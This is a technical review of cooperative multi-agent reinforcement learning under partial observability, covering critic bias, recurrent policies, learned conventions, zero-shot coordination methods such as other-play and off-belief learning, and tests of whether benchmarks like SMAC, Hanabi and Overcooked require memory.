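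The error comes from the usual way of training a critic, which builds each estimate on the estimate for the next step. A critic that learned the value of each action from complete returns would be correct in the coin example. But a critic that sees only the state must give the same value to two histories that lead to the same state, even if the agents will behave differently after them. Lyu and colleagues use this to prove that such a critic can be biased, and show that its bias can carry over to the actor's updates.

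In their Dec-Tiger example, the agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer, choosing at random if they have heard the tiger once on each side. Opening a door ends the episode. The table gives the value of listening together once more and then returning to this policy.

| What the agents have heard | True value | State-based critic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | −16.18 | −18.18 |
| Both heard "left" once | −1.00 | −18.18 |
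| One heard "left", the other "right" | −52.67 | −18.18 |
| Both heard "left" twice | 17.93 | −18.18 |
| One heard "left" twice, the other "right" twice | −102.00 | −18.18 |

Lyu and colleagues calculate the critic's value and the true values for the first and fourth rows, though their figure of 19.93 for the fourth row omits the 2 lost by listening. The other rows follow from the same rules. The critic receives the same tiger position at two listening steps and one opening step, so its estimate corresponds to a team that listens two thirds of the time. That makes three listens on average instead of two, which accounts for the extra loss of 2 at the start.

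In the other rows, the problem is much larger. Two agents that have both heard "left" twice are in an excellent position, and two that have heard opposite sides are heading for a loss of 100, but the critic gives both pairs the same value. Amato argues that a critic like this gives agents no reason to listen, so they would learn to open a door without listening first.

### Critics that see histories

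A critic that takes the histories as input can distinguish all five rows, which removes the bias. But it is harder to train, because it has to use rewards that may be rare and noisy to learn which parts of a long history matter. If it doesn't learn this, its estimates will still be wrong.

Another option is to give the critic both the histories and the state. Lyu and colleagues proved that this critic's updates are also unbiased, because for each joint history, its values average to the correct value over the states the team might be in. It often learns more easily than a critic with histories alone, though Amato says the exact reason is unclear.

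| Critic sees | Expected update if accurate | Variance of updates weighted by its values | Difficulty of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's history | Correct | Lowest of the unbiased critics | High, especially as partners change |
| All agents' histories | Correct | Same or higher | High with many agents |
| All histories and the state | Correct | Same or higher again | Often lower than with histories alone |
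| State only | May be biased | When unbiased, at least as high as with all histories | Usually lowest |

In a predator-and-prey task, the critic given both the history and the state clearly outperformed critics given only one. In most of the SMAC scenarios tested, state-based critics did best. A unit in SMAC sees everything within a certain range, and distant units rarely affect what it should do, so ignoring the history introduces little bias.

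A biased critic can accidentally help agents find a better policy. In one task, two agents can push a heavy box to a nearby target for a reward of 10 or to a distant one for 100. Agents with history-based critics settled for the nearby target, while those with a biased, state-based critic learned to reach the distant one. This can happen because the correct update leads only to a local optimum, and an error in the update can push the agents out of a poor one.

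### Why a recurrent policy may do no better

A recurrent network can represent any policy that a comparable feed-forward network can, because its output need not depend on its hidden state. If the recurrent network earns no more reward than the feed-forward one, there are three possible explanations, each with a different remedy.

A task may not need memory. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, robots trying to meet on a grid can go to an agreed square and wait. A larger network would not help here.

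A recurrent network may be unable to represent the policy the agent needs. In the hardness proof based on a $2^{100} \times 2^{100}$ board, an agent has to repeat a 200-bit location without error, so its hidden state needs at least $2^{200}$ possible values. Seven 32-bit numbers could hold this in principle, but gates that blend old and new values are unlikely to store information that densely.

Training may also fail to find a policy that the network could represent. The Dec-Tiger experiment is good evidence of this, because changing the critic changed how well the agents did, even though the critic plays no part in execution. Lyu and colleagues found another likely case in a recycling task where robots see only their own battery levels. To collect large items together, each robot has to estimate its partner's battery level from its own history, and none of the methods learned to do this.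 Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to the same problem as in the Climb Game, where an action looks bad until the partner also chooses it.

A researcher could find out whether a network is too limited or its training has failed by training the same network to copy a good policy from a planner. If the network learns to copy the policy, it can represent it, and the earlier failure came from the reinforcement learning.

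### Attention and retrieval

A GRU has to update its hidden state before it is clear what will matter later. A transformer instead keeps its earlier inputs and, at each step, takes an average of information from them, weighted according to what it is currently processing. This operation is called attention. In the corridor, a transformer could use the sign directly after ten blank steps, without relying on a stored value that could fade. However, its memory use grows with the history, and it can use only as much history as fits in its input. It also still has to learn which observations to give weight to. Amato warns that a recurrent network, or even a transformer, is usually not enough to solve that problem.

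Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent In-Context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval*, combine attention with a store of past experience. Their agents have a few episodes to adapt to an unfamiliar task, without any change to the network's weights. At each decision:

1. An agent's network converts its current trajectory, meaning its experience in this episode so far, into a list of numbers.
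2. The agent retrieves the stored trajectories with the most similar lists, favouring those that earned high rewards.
3. A transformer reads the retrieved trajectories followed by the current one, and chooses an action.

The network in the first step receives only local information, but it is trained to imitate a centralised network that receives every agent's observations and actions. The store at first supplies mostly experience from other tasks, then increasingly supplies the team's own attempts. In episode $t$ of $T$, the probability of drawing experience from other tasks is $e^{-\lambda t/T}$. With $\lambda = 2$, this probability is 37% halfway through.

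The method adapted to new tasks faster than earlier methods on SMAC and a food-gathering benchmark. The agents also receive the team's reward as an input, which agents do not observe in a standard Dec-POMDP. Memory can therefore help them work out which task they face, as well as what has happened in the current episode.

### Shared public histories

If agents all see the same public information, one recurrent network can summarise it for everyone. Wibault, Forkel and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games*, apply this to very large populations, such as investors who all see the same prices. Each agent acts on its own current state and a shared hidden state, which a GRU computes from the public history. If the network also had to process private histories, it would need a separate hidden state for each one, and the number of private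 histories grows exponentially.

The method assumes that once an agent knows its current state and the public history, its private past adds no information about the population. This resembles Nayyar and colleagues' approach, in which a coordinator acts on what everyone knows, but here each agent maximises its own reward rather than a team's, and the goal is to find an equilibrium.

Wibault and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In one, agents want to be near a beach bar while it is open but lose reward if they are beside it when it closes, which may happen halfway through the episode. They see the population's average position but not the time. Agents with recurrent policies learned to move away just before the possible closing time, while memoryless methods did poorly. In another environment, a model of an economy, a memoryless version of the method came about as close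 to equilibrium as the recurrent one, because prices reveal most of what matters. Only the agents with memory learned to spend their savings near the end of the episode, though.

Both behaviours depend on knowing how much time has passed, so the recurrent network may have helped mainly by keeping track of time. A comparison with a memoryless policy that also receives the time step would help test this.

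### The price of decentralisation

Researchers can measure how far trained agents fall short of a single controller with everyone's information if the problem is small enough. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems of up to four components that wear out. Each agent decides when to inspect or repair one component without seeing its exact condition. The "price of decentralisation" is the team's percentage loss compared with a near-optimal centralised policy computed with a POMDP solver.

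The loss depended strongly on redundancy. The decentralised methods lost 0.3% on average when the system needed all four components to work, and 10.3% when it needed only one. With only one needed, even the best method, which used a centralised critic, lost 6.3%. The pattern remained when Bhustali and colleagues removed the fixed cost of starting repairs or changed the penalty for a system failure. The trained agents still consistently outperformed carefully tuned maintenance rules.

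If every component is essential, each agent can focus on maintaining its own. With spare components, the value of repairing one depends on the condition of the others, so agents may all make repairs when one would be enough, or all wait for someone else to act. Bhustali and colleagues also analysed a one-step version of the problem and showed that methods that estimate the team's value by adding up a value for each agent can choose badly when there are spare components.

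The "price of decentralisation" includes losses from imperfect learning as well as from separating the agents. One method lost only 6.3%, so separation can account for at most that much of the 10.3% average loss. The rest reflects methods that failed to find a better decentralised policy. Working out how much of the 6.3% comes from separation and how much from imperfect learning would require the best decentralised joint policy, which is much harder to compute than the centralised one.

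## How agents trained together succeed without observing or remembering

Drivers avoid head-on collisions by keeping to one side of the road, and either side works as long as everyone has learned the same one. Such a rule is a convention, an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that works because the agents learned it together. Tessera and colleagues argue that conventions, rather than the recovery of a Markov signal, explain much of the success of recurrent policies in cooperative tasks. Agents that train together can settle on a fixed pattern, so none has to work out what its partners have seen or will do next. They attribute this to the tasks rather than the networks, and support their argument with a small game in which they could control what the agents knew.

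### The Prediction Game

In a game with four agents, each agent picks one of four actions at every step and predicts which actions the other three are picking at the same time. It sees only what its two neighbours did on the previous step. The team's reward depends only on how accurate its predictions are, so it doesn't matter which actions the agents pick as long as the others can predict them.

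Tessera and colleagues trained teams with independent PPO, giving each agent its own network. Some networks were recurrent and others were feed-forward, with no memory. They also trained blind versions of both, which received no input, not even the time step or their own past actions. A blind feed-forward agent can't tell one step from another, so it chooses actions with the same probabilities every time. A blind recurrent agent can at least count steps, because its hidden state can change without any input.

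In the first experiment, all four agents learned together. In the second, the researchers replaced two members of each trained team with agents that followed fixed cycles of actions. The table gives average scores over ten training runs.

| Type of agent | Original team | Two members replaced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind recurrent | 8.94 | 4.57 |
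| Blind feed-forward | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others in the original teams. The agents that could see made little use of what they saw. Tessera and colleagues measured this with mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An agent's action and three predictions can form $4^4 = 256$ combinations, so its observation could carry up to 8 bits of information about which combination it chose. The measured values were low for both observations and hidden states, and records of the agents' behaviour showed that they kept choosing particular actions.

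Scores roughly halved when the two partners changed, which is about what would happen if the remaining learners kept repeating their old predictions. Each learner has to predict one fellow learner and two cycling partners. With its old predictions, it should always be right about its fellow learner and right about each cycling partner a quarter of the time. Half of its predictions would then be correct, for a score of about 5 if only the learners' predictions count. The two learners may therefore have gone on predicting each other perfectly, but they did not respond to the newcomers. The recurrent agents could have watched and remembered the newcomers, but they did not do clearly better than the blind agents.

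In the third experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained two learners from scratch alongside two cycling partners. One such partner might repeat the sequence 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, starting at a random point in each episode. A memoryless agent that sees this partner play 1 should predict another 1, and will be right two times in three. An agent that remembers how often the partner has repeated its action can also predict the switch. The recurrent agents did learn to predict their partners, while the memoryless ones did worse and the blind ones failed. Mutual information was also much higher than before, for both observations and hidden states.

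### When ignoring observations is the right policy

Suppose all four agents always pick action 1 and predict that the others will too. Every prediction is correct, so no joint policy can do better. Any other fixed assignment of actions works equally well, so the team has 256 perfect patterns to choose from. Once the team has settled on one, the agents learn nothing new from their observations, so even an exact multi-agent belief would not help them.

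The shared reward also pushes the team towards a pattern like this. An agent earns more when its partners predict it correctly, and an agent that never changes its behaviour is easiest to predict. The cycling partners in the third experiment don't respond to this incentive, which is why the learners had to watch them.

So the agents in the first experiment made no mistake by ignoring their observations. Their success shows that the task is easy, not that recurrent networks cannot track partners. The third experiment shows that they can. Tessera and colleagues accept this and conclude that the environment has to make such tracking necessary.

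The mutual information can't exceed the amount by which an agent's actions vary, so an agent that always does the same thing scores zero even if its hidden state contains a perfect record of its partners. A low value means that the memory has little effect on what the agent does, but finding out what the memory contains requires a different kind of test.

The Prediction Game confirms that a team can perform well without recovering a Markov signal. But it was designed to have 256 perfect fixed patterns, so it cannot show how many other tasks allow recurrent teams to succeed through conventions, or therefore how often they do. The experiments also cover only independent PPO without shared networks, a limitation stated in the original paper. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) later examined existing benchmarks, distinguishing whether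 agents use their history from whether tasks require it.

### Whether strangers are a fair test

The goal in a Dec-POMDP is to find the best joint policy, and each agent may rely on its partners to follow their parts of it. A team that scores 9.97 with its own members has met that goal. Tessera and colleagues call the learned conventions brittle because they fail with new partners, but training did not reward the team for working with new partners.

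Failing with strangers also doesn't show that an agent follows a convention, because an agent that reasons perfectly about the partners it knows can fail too. Suppose an agent computes exact multi-agent beliefs and its old partner always played action 1. If a stranger plays action 2, to which the agent assigns zero probability, the agent can't use Bayes' rule to update its belief. It would need to start with some probability that its partner follows a different policy, and it had no reason to do that in the original problem.

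The test is fair if the claim is that agents have learned a general skill of modelling others. It is also the right test for agents that will meet strangers. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Two robots trained together can learn which way to swerve, but robots from different makers may not have learned the same rule, so slowing down may be wiser even if it takes longer.

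*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) treats coordinating with unfamiliar partners as a separate problem from training a team that will stay together. In zero-shot coordination, agents trained separately have to work together without practice, and each designer knows that the others are preparing for the same situation. Ad hoc teamwork is broader, since an agent may have to join partners that were never designed to work with unfamiliar agents. Playing with the cycling partners in the Prediction Game is ad hoc teamwork, and the trained teams had not been prepared for that or for zero-shot coordination.

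### Open-loop play in StarCraft

The Prediction Game was built to make a point, but something similar happened in SMAC, a StarCraft benchmark that many researchers had used to compare Dec-POMDP methods. In their paper *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained open-loop policies on SMAC. Each agent knew only the time step and which unit it controlled, so it could not see its allies or enemies. The critic still received the full state during training.

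With MAPPO, open-loop teams did as well as teams with full observations in several scenarios. In others, such as one with 27 units against 30, they won often but less often than the teams that could see. In the corridor scenario, where six units have to hold a narrow passage against 24 enemies, they learned nothing useful. Ellis and colleagues also tried QMIX, which learns to estimate the value of the team's joint actions. At least one of the two methods produced a good open-loop policy in all but four of the 14 scenarios.

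Even those four may have good open-loop policies that neither method found. In a scenario with two units against 64, open-loop teams trained with MAPPO learned nothing, but those trained with QMIX did well.

Open-loop play works because the original scenarios always start with the same units in the same places, and little that happens afterwards is random. If the start and the transitions are completely deterministic, each sequence of joint actions always earns the same total reward. Even a well-informed policy can only produce one of these sequences, so it can't beat the best of them. The agents can memorise that sequence and ignore everything they see, so noisy or missing observations don't make the task harder in principle. This no longer holds if the start is random. The robots on partly blocked roads, for example, need to look at the roads even though their own movements are deterministic.

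Ellis and colleagues therefore redesigned the benchmark as SMACv2, which randomises the units and their starting positions in each episode and varies sight and attack ranges by unit type. Open-loop teams failed to learn a good policy on any of its maps, even those where QMIX and MAPPO often won.

Randomness forces agents to observe, but they might still manage without considering what their partners know. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" when one agent sees something that matters to another's decision and the other can neither see nor infer it. The original benchmark had little of this, because units could see further than they could shoot and so usually saw every enemy they might attack. An extra version of SMACv2 adds it by letting the first unit to spot an enemy go on seeing it, while the enemy may stay invisible to the rest of the team even at close range.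 QMIX and MAPPO struggled to reach even modest win rates when the enemy always stayed invisible to the rest of the team, but came close to solving some maps when every unit could see every enemy in range.

### Recurrent agents that model their partners

A standard recurrent agent can learn about its partner without any special design if the task gives it a reason to. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied this using a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. They trained one GRU agent with PPO alongside many partners with fixed policies. Some partners were quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, while others were the reverse. The agent wasn't told its partner's speeds, but it could choose which of the two jobs the partner did.

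The agent was therefore in a similar position to one in Dec-Tiger that doesn't know whether its partner is cautious or hasty. The recurrent agent earned more reward than a memoryless one and more than a recurrent agent trained with a single partner, even though the test partners had combinations of speeds it had not met in training. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at.

To see what the network stored about its partner, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the partner's speeds from the hidden state. The probe did no better than chance at the start of an episode and improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. It was most accurate for the agent that had trained with varied partners and could assign their jobs. It was less accurate for the agent trained with a single partner, and less accurate still for the agent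 that had trained with varied partners but could not influence them.

An agent trained with one partner had no reason to learn to tell partners apart, yet its hidden state still contained some information about their speeds. A partner's behaviour affects what the agent sees, and a recurrent network may retain traces of it whether or not they are useful. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of partner modelling on its own. It is stronger evidence that the information became clearer when the agent could act on it, and that the agent's choice of jobs matched its partner's strengths.

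The agent could also adapt during an episode. Halfway through, one test replaced a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients with one that was fast at serving. Soup production dropped and then recovered as the agent reassigned the work. An agent that had memorised a good division of labour for the whole episode would not have recovered.

Mon-Williams and colleagues tested "blind" agents too, though theirs could still sense their own position, their orientation and what they were holding. They could not see their partners, whose reliability varied between episodes. Recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, against 5.8 for recurrent agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for memoryless agents. The difference between the two recurrent groups suggests that experience with different partners helped. The memoryless agents' much lower score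 is harder to attribute to a lack of partner modelling, because an agent that can see only its own square also needs memory to keep track of the kitchen.

In both this study and the third Prediction Game experiment, the partners to be modelled had fixed policies that varied between episodes. Neither shows that recurrent agents model one another when they all learn together and could settle on a convention instead.

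### Training agents to avoid arbitrary conventions

Researchers who want agents to work with strangers have tried to change the training so that arbitrary conventions don't form. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players who train together will learn to pull the same one of the nine. Two strangers who have each learned this with other partners will match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do much better to pull the tenth lever, the only one they can both single out.

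Their method, other-play, finds this solution by using symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a problem that leave it unchanged. In each training episode, it randomly relabels the nine equivalent levers separately for each agent. A convention such as "pull the third lever" then stops working, because the agents' third levers are no longer the same one.

The method was tested on Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. Players use a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers, and the team scores up to 25 points for playing cards in the right order. Agents trained by ordinary self-play, all with recurrent networks, averaged 23.97 with the partners they trained with but only 2.52 with partners from other training runs. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".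 Relabelling the colours during training raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32. The score reached 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which of their own cards were playable.

Other-play also helped agents play with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. But the method needs a list of the problem's symmetries, and it can't remove conventions that don't depend on them. For example, an agent can still learn that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card".

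*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead changes how agents interpret their partners' past actions. An agent learns to act as if all past actions had come from a player choosing at random, while expecting sensible play from now on. A random player is equally likely to take a given action whatever it has seen, so this probability cancels out of the multi-agent belief update, and the partner's choice reveals nothing about its private information. If a partner says that a card is green, the agent learns the card's colour but doesn't infer that the card is safe to play.

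In a small example, Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. Self-play teams use the light, but half learn that "on" means "cat" and half that it means "dog", so agents from different teams either earn 10 points or lose 10 when paired. Off-belief agents can't give the light a meaning, so Alice gives up 5 points to show Bob the pet, and they always earn 5 overall.

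In Hanabi, this produced agents that scored 20.92 with their own partners and 20.85 with unfamiliar ones. Repeating the method, with each new agent interpreting past actions as if the previous one had taken them, restores some inference in a controlled way. After four rounds, the scores were 24.10 and 23.76. Separate training runs are guaranteed to reach the same policy only when agents take turns. If agents act simultaneously, the designer first has to order their actions, and the order chosen can affect the result.

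Increasing the entropy bonus beyond its usual size is a much simpler change that also works well in Hanabi. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO usually include this bonus, a small reward for keeping actions random, so that the agent keeps exploring. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a large enough bonus, exact and continuous updates to a policy stored as a table lead to the same joint policy from any starting point. That policy treats equivalent options alike, so it makes no arbitrary choice between them. An earlier version of the theorem also covered noisy updates in separate steps, which are closer to real training, but Forkel and colleagues found an error in the proof and now offer that part as a conjecture.

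After training, the agents always take their most probable action instead of sampling one. The table compares this method with the others in two-player Hanabi.

| Training method | Own partners | Unfamiliar partners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, one round | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, four rounds | 24.10 | 23.76 |
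| Independent PPO, entropy bonus 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Independent PPO, entropy bonus 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

In two-player Hanabi, a team can avoid incompatible conventions with almost no loss in performance. Memory also helps, since feed-forward agents needed a much larger bonus than recurrent ones before they became compatible with agents they hadn't trained with. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent that remembers only its latest observation has trouble working out what its partner means, and so depends more on specialised signals.

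The larger bonus can also prevent coordination. Suppose Alice can either show Bob the pet, which subtracts 8 from the reward, or end the game for a reward of 1. If Bob always guessed correctly, showing him the pet would earn 2. But if he guesses correctly with probability $p$, it earns $20p - 18$ on average, which exceeds 1 only if $p$ is above 95%. A bonus large enough to stop the agents from giving the light a meaning also makes Bob too unreliable, so Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents became compatible with strangers only when the bonus was so large that they could no longer learn to play well.

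Avoiding conventions doesn't prepare an agent for partners that use them. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) criticises zero-shot methods in general for this, and the Hanabi results support the criticism. Other-play agents scored only 4.05 with an agent that signalled mainly through colours, because they had themselves come to rely on numbers.

In some tasks, agents need to agree on something that neither can single out in advance. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two agents have to choose the same one of five equivalent cards. Other-play agents and agents with a large entropy bonus matched unfamiliar partners no more often than chance. Benintendi and colleagues then let each agent see which parts of the scene its partner's network was attending to, and trained the agents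 to attend to the same object. These agents converged on a card over seven steps, then chose the same card as an unfamiliar partner 82% of the time.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the other agents received no information about their partners during the game. Without a convention or a signal, no training method could have done better than chance. The method also outperformed the alternatives with unfamiliar partners in a food-gathering task, and had the highest average in a version of Overcooked where only one cook knows the recipe. It scored 132.2 there, against 125.3 for agents with a large entropy bonus, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of the second figure.

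## Testing whether a benchmark needs memory

Because teams can succeed through conventions, a high score on a benchmark does not show that its tasks need memory. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera and colleagues tested 37 tasks, which they call scenarios, from widely used benchmarks. They count hidden information as relevant to a scenario if recurrent agents score higher than feed-forward ones and the recurrent agents' actions depend on their histories. They require the second condition because a recurrent network might do better for an unrelated reason, such as being easier to train.

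### Comparing returns with and without memory

The first step is to train a recurrent team and a feed-forward team on the same scenario, with the same algorithm and random seed, and calculate the gap

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}}),$$

where $J$ is a team's average return after training. Repeating this with other seeds gives a set of gaps, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether they tend to be positive.

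The test ranks the gaps by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. With ten gaps, the result is significant at the 5% level if this sum is at most 10. The recurrent teams could lose the four closest comparisons and the result would still be significant, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. It would not be significant if they lost the two comparisons with the largest gaps, since 9 + 10 = 19.

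### Measuring dependence in bits

The remaining tests use mutual information, which is based on entropy. The entropy of a quantity $X$ measures how uncertain it is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the average amount by which learning $Y$ reduces the entropy of $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

In Dec-Tiger, the tiger's position starts with an entropy of 1 bit. After one sound, the probabilities are 85% and 15% and the entropy is 0.61 bits, so the sound carries 0.39 bits of information about the tiger's position.

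Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, is the amount of information $Y$ adds about $X$ when $Z is already known. For example, at the third step of the best three-step plan for Dec-Tiger, if an agent has just heard "left", there is a 74.5% chance that its earlier sound was also "left". If it was, the agent opens the right door. Otherwise it listens. The latest sound alone leaves 0.82 bits of uncertainty about the agent's action. The earlier sound removes all of it, so the agent's history adds 0.82 bits to its current observation.

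Tessera and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent's history and to its partners. In the table, $h_i$ is agent $i$'s history before its current observation $o_i$, and $a_i$ is its current action. A recurrent agent's hidden state stands in for its history, and a window of recent steps does so for a feed-forward agent.

| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| History–action relevance | $I(h_1; a_1 \mid o_1)$ | How much agent 1's past helps to predict its action, beyond its current observation |
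| Private information flow | $I(h_1, o_1; a_2 \mid h_2, o_2)$ | How much agent 1's information helps to predict agent 2's action, beyond agent 2's own information |
| Action–action coupling | $I(a_1; a_2 \mid o_1, o_2)$ | How closely the agents' actions at the same step are linked, beyond what their observations explain |
| Directed action information | $I(h_1; a_2 \mid h_2)$, averaged over steps | How much agent 1's past helps to predict agent 2's next action, beyond agent 2's own past |

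Each value is then divided by the maximum entropy it could remove, which puts it between 0 and 1. In the Dec-Tiger example, the normalised history–action relevance is 1. A companion measure, $I(o_1; a_1)$, is the information the current observation alone provides about the action. In the example, this is 0.745 bits, or 48% of the action's entropy.

The last two measures detect different kinds of coordination. Suppose agent 1 chooses between two actions at random, and agent 2 sees each choice one step late and copies it. Agent 1's past then gives 1 bit of information about agent 2's next action, but their actions at any one step are unrelated. If the agents instead see nothing and follow a shared timetable, both choosing A on odd steps and B on even ones, each agent's action reveals the other's, so their same-step coupling is 1 bit even though neither influences the other.

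### The shuffled baseline

With limited data, estimates of how strongly two quantities are related are often above zero even when the quantities are unrelated. To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffle each agent's actions within each episode and recalculate every measure. Shuffling preserves how often each action occurs but breaks its links with observations, histories and other agents. They treat a value as meaningful if it exceeds the average of the shuffled values.

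They then apply four rules:

- Memory helps if the gap in returns is significant and the recurrent agents' history–action relevance exceeds its baseline.
- Teammates' information helps to predict actions if private information flow exceeds its baseline.
- Agents coordinate within a step if action–action coupling exceeds its baseline.
- Agents coordinate over time if directed action information exceeds its baseline.

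A scenario's score on each measure is the highest value that any agent reaches under any training method. A scenario lacks a property only if no agent shows it under any method.

These rules make it easy to find a property. If two quantities were unrelated and shuffling reproduced the estimator's errors well, the real value would still exceed the shuffled average about half the time. Taking the highest of several values makes this even more likely. A stricter test would require the real value to exceed 95% of the shuffled values.

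### Results for 37 scenarios

The scenarios come from five benchmark families. In the multi-particle environments (MPE), simple agents move around a plane, and in one task a speaker must guide a listener to a target that only the speaker can identify. SMAX is a faster reimplementation of SMAC, with the original maps (V1) and randomised ones in the style of SMACv2 (V2). In MaBrax, each agent controls some of the joints of a simulated robot. The other two families are two-player Hanabi and Overcooked, which has two versions, the second of which hides information from individual cooks.

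Tessera and colleagues trained recurrent and feed-forward teams with independent PPO and MAPPO, using ten seeds for each. In the original Overcooked, they used only independent PPO because every agent sees everything. Agents did not share networks, and they tuned the learning settings separately for each scenario.

| Benchmark | Memory raises returns | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
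|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, V1 maps | 9 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, V2 maps | 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 16 of 37 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

History–action relevance exceeded its baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised returns in only 16 of them, or 43%. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents often keep track of past information that gives them no advantage, and that success on these benchmarks rarely requires agents to infer hidden states from history and coordinate using private information.

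Tessera and colleagues had already compared recurrent and feed-forward networks on a smaller scale, using only independent PPO, in their 2025 paper *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. They found that the two did about equally well in Hanabi, feed-forward agents did better in MaBrax, and recurrent agents did much better in SMAX. They suggest that robots in MaBrax have little use for memory because the current angles and speeds of their joints largely determine what they should do next.

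The later results for Hanabi and SMAX agree with the earlier ones, but those for MaBrax are more mixed. Recurrent agents had the higher median return in three of the five MaBrax scenarios. Their median was 452 higher with one walking robot and 1,028 lower with a four-legged one. The later study trained agents for ten times as many steps and added MAPPO, so the result of a memory test on a given task can depend on how the agents are trained.

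### What the 43% hides

Overcooked accounts for 16 of the 21 scenarios in which memory brought no significant gain. Its five V1 layouts are fully observable, so the team faces an ordinary MDP and doesn't need memory. These layouts are a useful check on the method, but they can't show that a partially observable benchmark fails to test memory. Memory helps in 16 of the 32 scenarios that remain without them, and in 16 of the 21 that remain without either version of Overcooked.

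The choice of scenarios doesn't explain the whole result, however. Averaging the success rates of the five benchmark families gives 44%, almost the same as the original figure. But neither number describes a typical benchmark, because memory helped in all 15 MPE and SMAX scenarios and in only one of the other 22. Even that one is weak evidence, because testing 22 scenarios at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average if memory made no difference in any of them.

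A non-significant gap also doesn't show that the two kinds of agent perform equally well. The paper's abstract says reactive policies "match" memory-based ones in over half the scenarios, but the paper tested only whether recurrent agents were better. To show that the two match, researchers would have to decide how large a gap would still be unimportant, then show that the true gap is probably smaller.

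In many of these scenarios, the recurrent agents did worse. Their median return was lower in nine of the eleven Overcooked V2 layouts, and in one V1 layout it was lower by 220. Since a recurrent network can ignore its hidden state, the shortfall must come from training. If training problems can lower returns this much, they can also hide a real benefit of memory.

The positive results need some caution too. In MPE, the feed-forward MAPPO agents trained on 128 copies of the environment at once, while the recurrent ones trained on 16. Both had the same total experience, so the feed-forward agents went through only an eighth as many rounds of collecting data and updating their networks, which may explain some of their disadvantage.

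In SMAX, a recurrent agent may outperform a feed-forward one just by counting steps, which a feed-forward agent can't do unless its observations reveal the time. Knowing the time step was enough for open-loop teams to do well in several of the original SMAC scenarios. Giving it to the feed-forward agents would show how much of the performance gap remains.

### Measures that should be zero

Feed-forward agents provide a check on the estimates of history use. Their actions depend only on the current observation, so their history–action relevance should be zero. Yet for the four-legged robot in MaBrax, the estimate was 0.46 for feed-forward agents trained with independent PPO and 0.02 for recurrent ones. In one Overcooked V1 layout, it was 0.17 for feed-forward agents and 0.09 for recurrent ones.

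One likely reason is that the estimator compares similar moments, and there may be no two observations exactly alike. Recent observations can then help identify the current one, which makes them look useful for predicting the action. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the link between the action and the current observation. The finding that agents use history in all 37 scenarios is therefore much less secure than it looks. Because every scenario passes this part of the test, the verdict on whether memory helps depends entirely on returns.

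Private information flow has a more basic problem, which is that its exact value is zero for every joint policy if agents make their random choices independently. In a Dec-POMDP, an agent's action can depend only on its own history and its own random choices. Once we know agent 2's complete history, learning agent 1's therefore cannot improve our prediction of what agent 2 will do. The value is still zero if we replace the history with a hidden state, because the hidden state and the new observation together determine the probability of each action.

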